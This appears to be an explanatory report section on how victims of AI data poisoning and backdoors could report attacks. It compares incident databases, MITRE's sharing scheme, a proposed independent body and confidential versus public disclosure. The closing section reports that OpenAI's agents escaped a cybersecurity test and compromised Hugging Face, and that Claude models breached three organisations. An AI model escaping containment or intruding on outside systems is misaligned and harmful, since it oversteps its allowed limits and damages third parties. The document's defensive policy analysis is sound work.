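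A CVE-style record could work for some kinds of poisoning, so "doomed to fail" is too strong. A public dataset has a name and can have version numbers, so a record could identify version 2.1 as containing 300 poisoned images and list their hashes. The dataset's maintainer could then remove the images, as a software maker fixes a flaw. Models already trained on the dataset would still be difficult to repair, but their makers would know that they had a problem. The argument is much stronger for private data such as the bank's.

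### Where could the bank send a report?

The bank could choose from several databases, but few suit its case. Schemes for recording harm from AI leave out much of what a defender needs. Bieringer and colleagues examined a common reporting format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its 29 fields cover matters such as who suffered harm and how, but none covers who attacked the system or what the attacker could do.

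They also compared nine collections as they stood on 25 June 2025. The AI Risk Database lists weaknesses in models, huntr rewards people who find flaws in AI software, and LVE collects weaknesses in language models. The other six record incidents or case studies.

| Collection | Entries | Main sources | Includes attacks on AI? | Enough detail to reproduce cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Over 4,500 | Research papers and media | Yes, among other subjects | No |
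| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Direct submissions | Yes, exclusively | Yes |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | Direct submissions | No, only ordinary security flaws | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | Research papers and media | Yes, among other subjects | No |
| Deepfake database | 200 | Media | No | No |
| AVID | 53 | Research papers and media | Yes, among other subjects | No |
| LVE | 36 | Research papers, media and submissions | Yes, among other subjects | Yes |
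| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Anonymous reports | Yes, among other subjects | No |
| MITRE's case studies | 31 | Research papers and media | Yes, among other subjects | No |

Bieringer and colleagues say the AI Risk Database has few incidents, so most of its entries are probably weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. Only the smallest collections took anonymous reports or focused on documented attacks, and the two largest incident databases relied on published material. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) likewise finds that the AI Incident Database and a similar one draw mainly on news and trade media. An attack that the victim does not disclose is therefore unlikely to appear in either.

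These databases have grown since then. After removing duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 across the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. They counted another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. Journalists and volunteers are recording more harm from AI, but the larger counts provide little information about poisoning.

For the bank, the choice in practice is between four channels:

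- **The AI Incident Database** accepts submissions from anyone, but it is public and concentrates on harm or near harm. Its editors might accept the 300 records as a near miss.
- **AVID** has a place for AI vulnerabilities, including the VirusTotal case. It is also public, and in June 2025 it had only 53 entries.
- **CVE** would suit a flaw in the bank's software, and it already has records about AI toolkits such as TensorFlow. The bank has no flawed product to name.
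- **MITRE's AI incident sharing scheme** is the best fit. MITRE started it in 2024 so that organisations could share protected, anonymised accounts of attacks on AI. Bieringer and colleagues call it the only effort focused on AI security reporting.

There seems to be no public count of the poisoning reports that any of these channels received in 2026. An outsider can't tell whether MITRE's scheme is receiving many reports in confidence or hardly any.

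### An independent body

Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent organisation to receive reports of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents. It would check claims confidentially, for example by confirming that a substitute model reproduces the original fault, and would keep the company's identity hidden. Researchers could have restricted access to the details, while the public would see only totals. Reports would be machine-readable so that the organisation could process many of them. Regular audits would help it earn companies' trust.

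They would prefer not to leave this to a national government. In April 2025 MITRE warned that US funding for CVE, the world's main catalogue of software flaws, was about to run out, which showed how much the catalogue depended on one country's budget. They also considered insurers, which have a legitimate interest in the data, but concluded that an independent body would be better.

The proposed confidentiality would reduce the bank's fear of exposure, but the bank would still have no reason to report unless members received useful warnings in return. The paper also doesn't say who would pay for the organisation. The organisation would be an attractive target because it would hold details of successful attacks on many companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, to which 23 experts contributed, raises the same concern about incident reporting for AI agents, and adds that reports could leak private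 data.

Such a body also could not verify a report if the original records were gone, or learn of attacks that no victim had noticed. It would work best in cases like the bank's, where the victim has found suspicious data but doesn't know what it means. If three banks each reported 300 suspicious labels from the same supplier, their reports together would be much better evidence of an attack than any one of them alone.

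### Should reports be confidential or public?

Confidential sharing suits an attack on private data. The bank could tell its supplier and other banks which kind of payment had false labels, when they arrived and how the analyst found them, without revealing any customer's name or the filter's design. Other banks could then watch the same supplier without the attacker learning that the bank had noticed. A public announcement would warn the attacker to change methods.

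Publishing details can also make a backdoor more dangerous. Anyone who learns the trigger could use it against every affected model until the model's maker repairs or withdraws it, which could take far longer than installing a software update. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful examples and release them in batches, so that model makers have time to prepare and can share the work.

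However, confidential warnings reach only people the sender can identify. Nobody could list all the image generators derived from LAION-5B, so a private message about a poisoned public dataset would miss many of its users. The maintainer of such a dataset should first warn the known users and remove the bad files, then publish the affected versions and hashes. The maintainer can withhold the trigger for longer, because users don't need it to check whether they have the files.

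Public disclosure can also make organisations behave better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. They also cite an audit of AI products whose makers reduced differences in error rates after the auditors published their findings. But a duty to disclose doesn't guarantee useful information. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began warning about them whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less predictive of later breaches.

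A sensible compromise for private data would be for organisations to report poisoning confidentially, with only the totals published. Researchers could then estimate how often organisations detect poisoning. When a public dataset or model is poisoned, users' need to know outweighs the maintainer's embarrassment.

### Why did AI laboratories publish their agents' intrusions?

In 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed security incidents far more embarrassing than 300 bad labels. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

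In both cases the AI systems had harmed outside organisations, which could examine their own logs and disclose what they found. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The attack was already public by then, though OpenAI could still choose how to explain its part.

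The incidents were also easier to establish than poisoning, where a company may have to work out whether a few odd labels changed a model. An intrusion into somebody else's computer is a definite event, and the companies had records of what their agents had done. This explanation is inferred from the circumstances, and the companies may also have wanted to show regulators that they could be trusted.

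The law may also have had an influence. OpenAI informed the public and the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a separate timetable for the most capable of these models, with a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers and trainers disagree on whether OpenAI had to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required the report.

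Disclosure can be slow even when there is an outside victim. The breaches that Anthropic announced at the end of July dated back to April. But in a typical poisoning case, the organisation that finds the poison is itself the victim, and nobody else has records of the attack. The nearest equivalent to the Hugging Face case would be a backdoor in a free model that let an attacker into a customer's systems. The customer could investigate and publish first, which would force the model's maker to respond.
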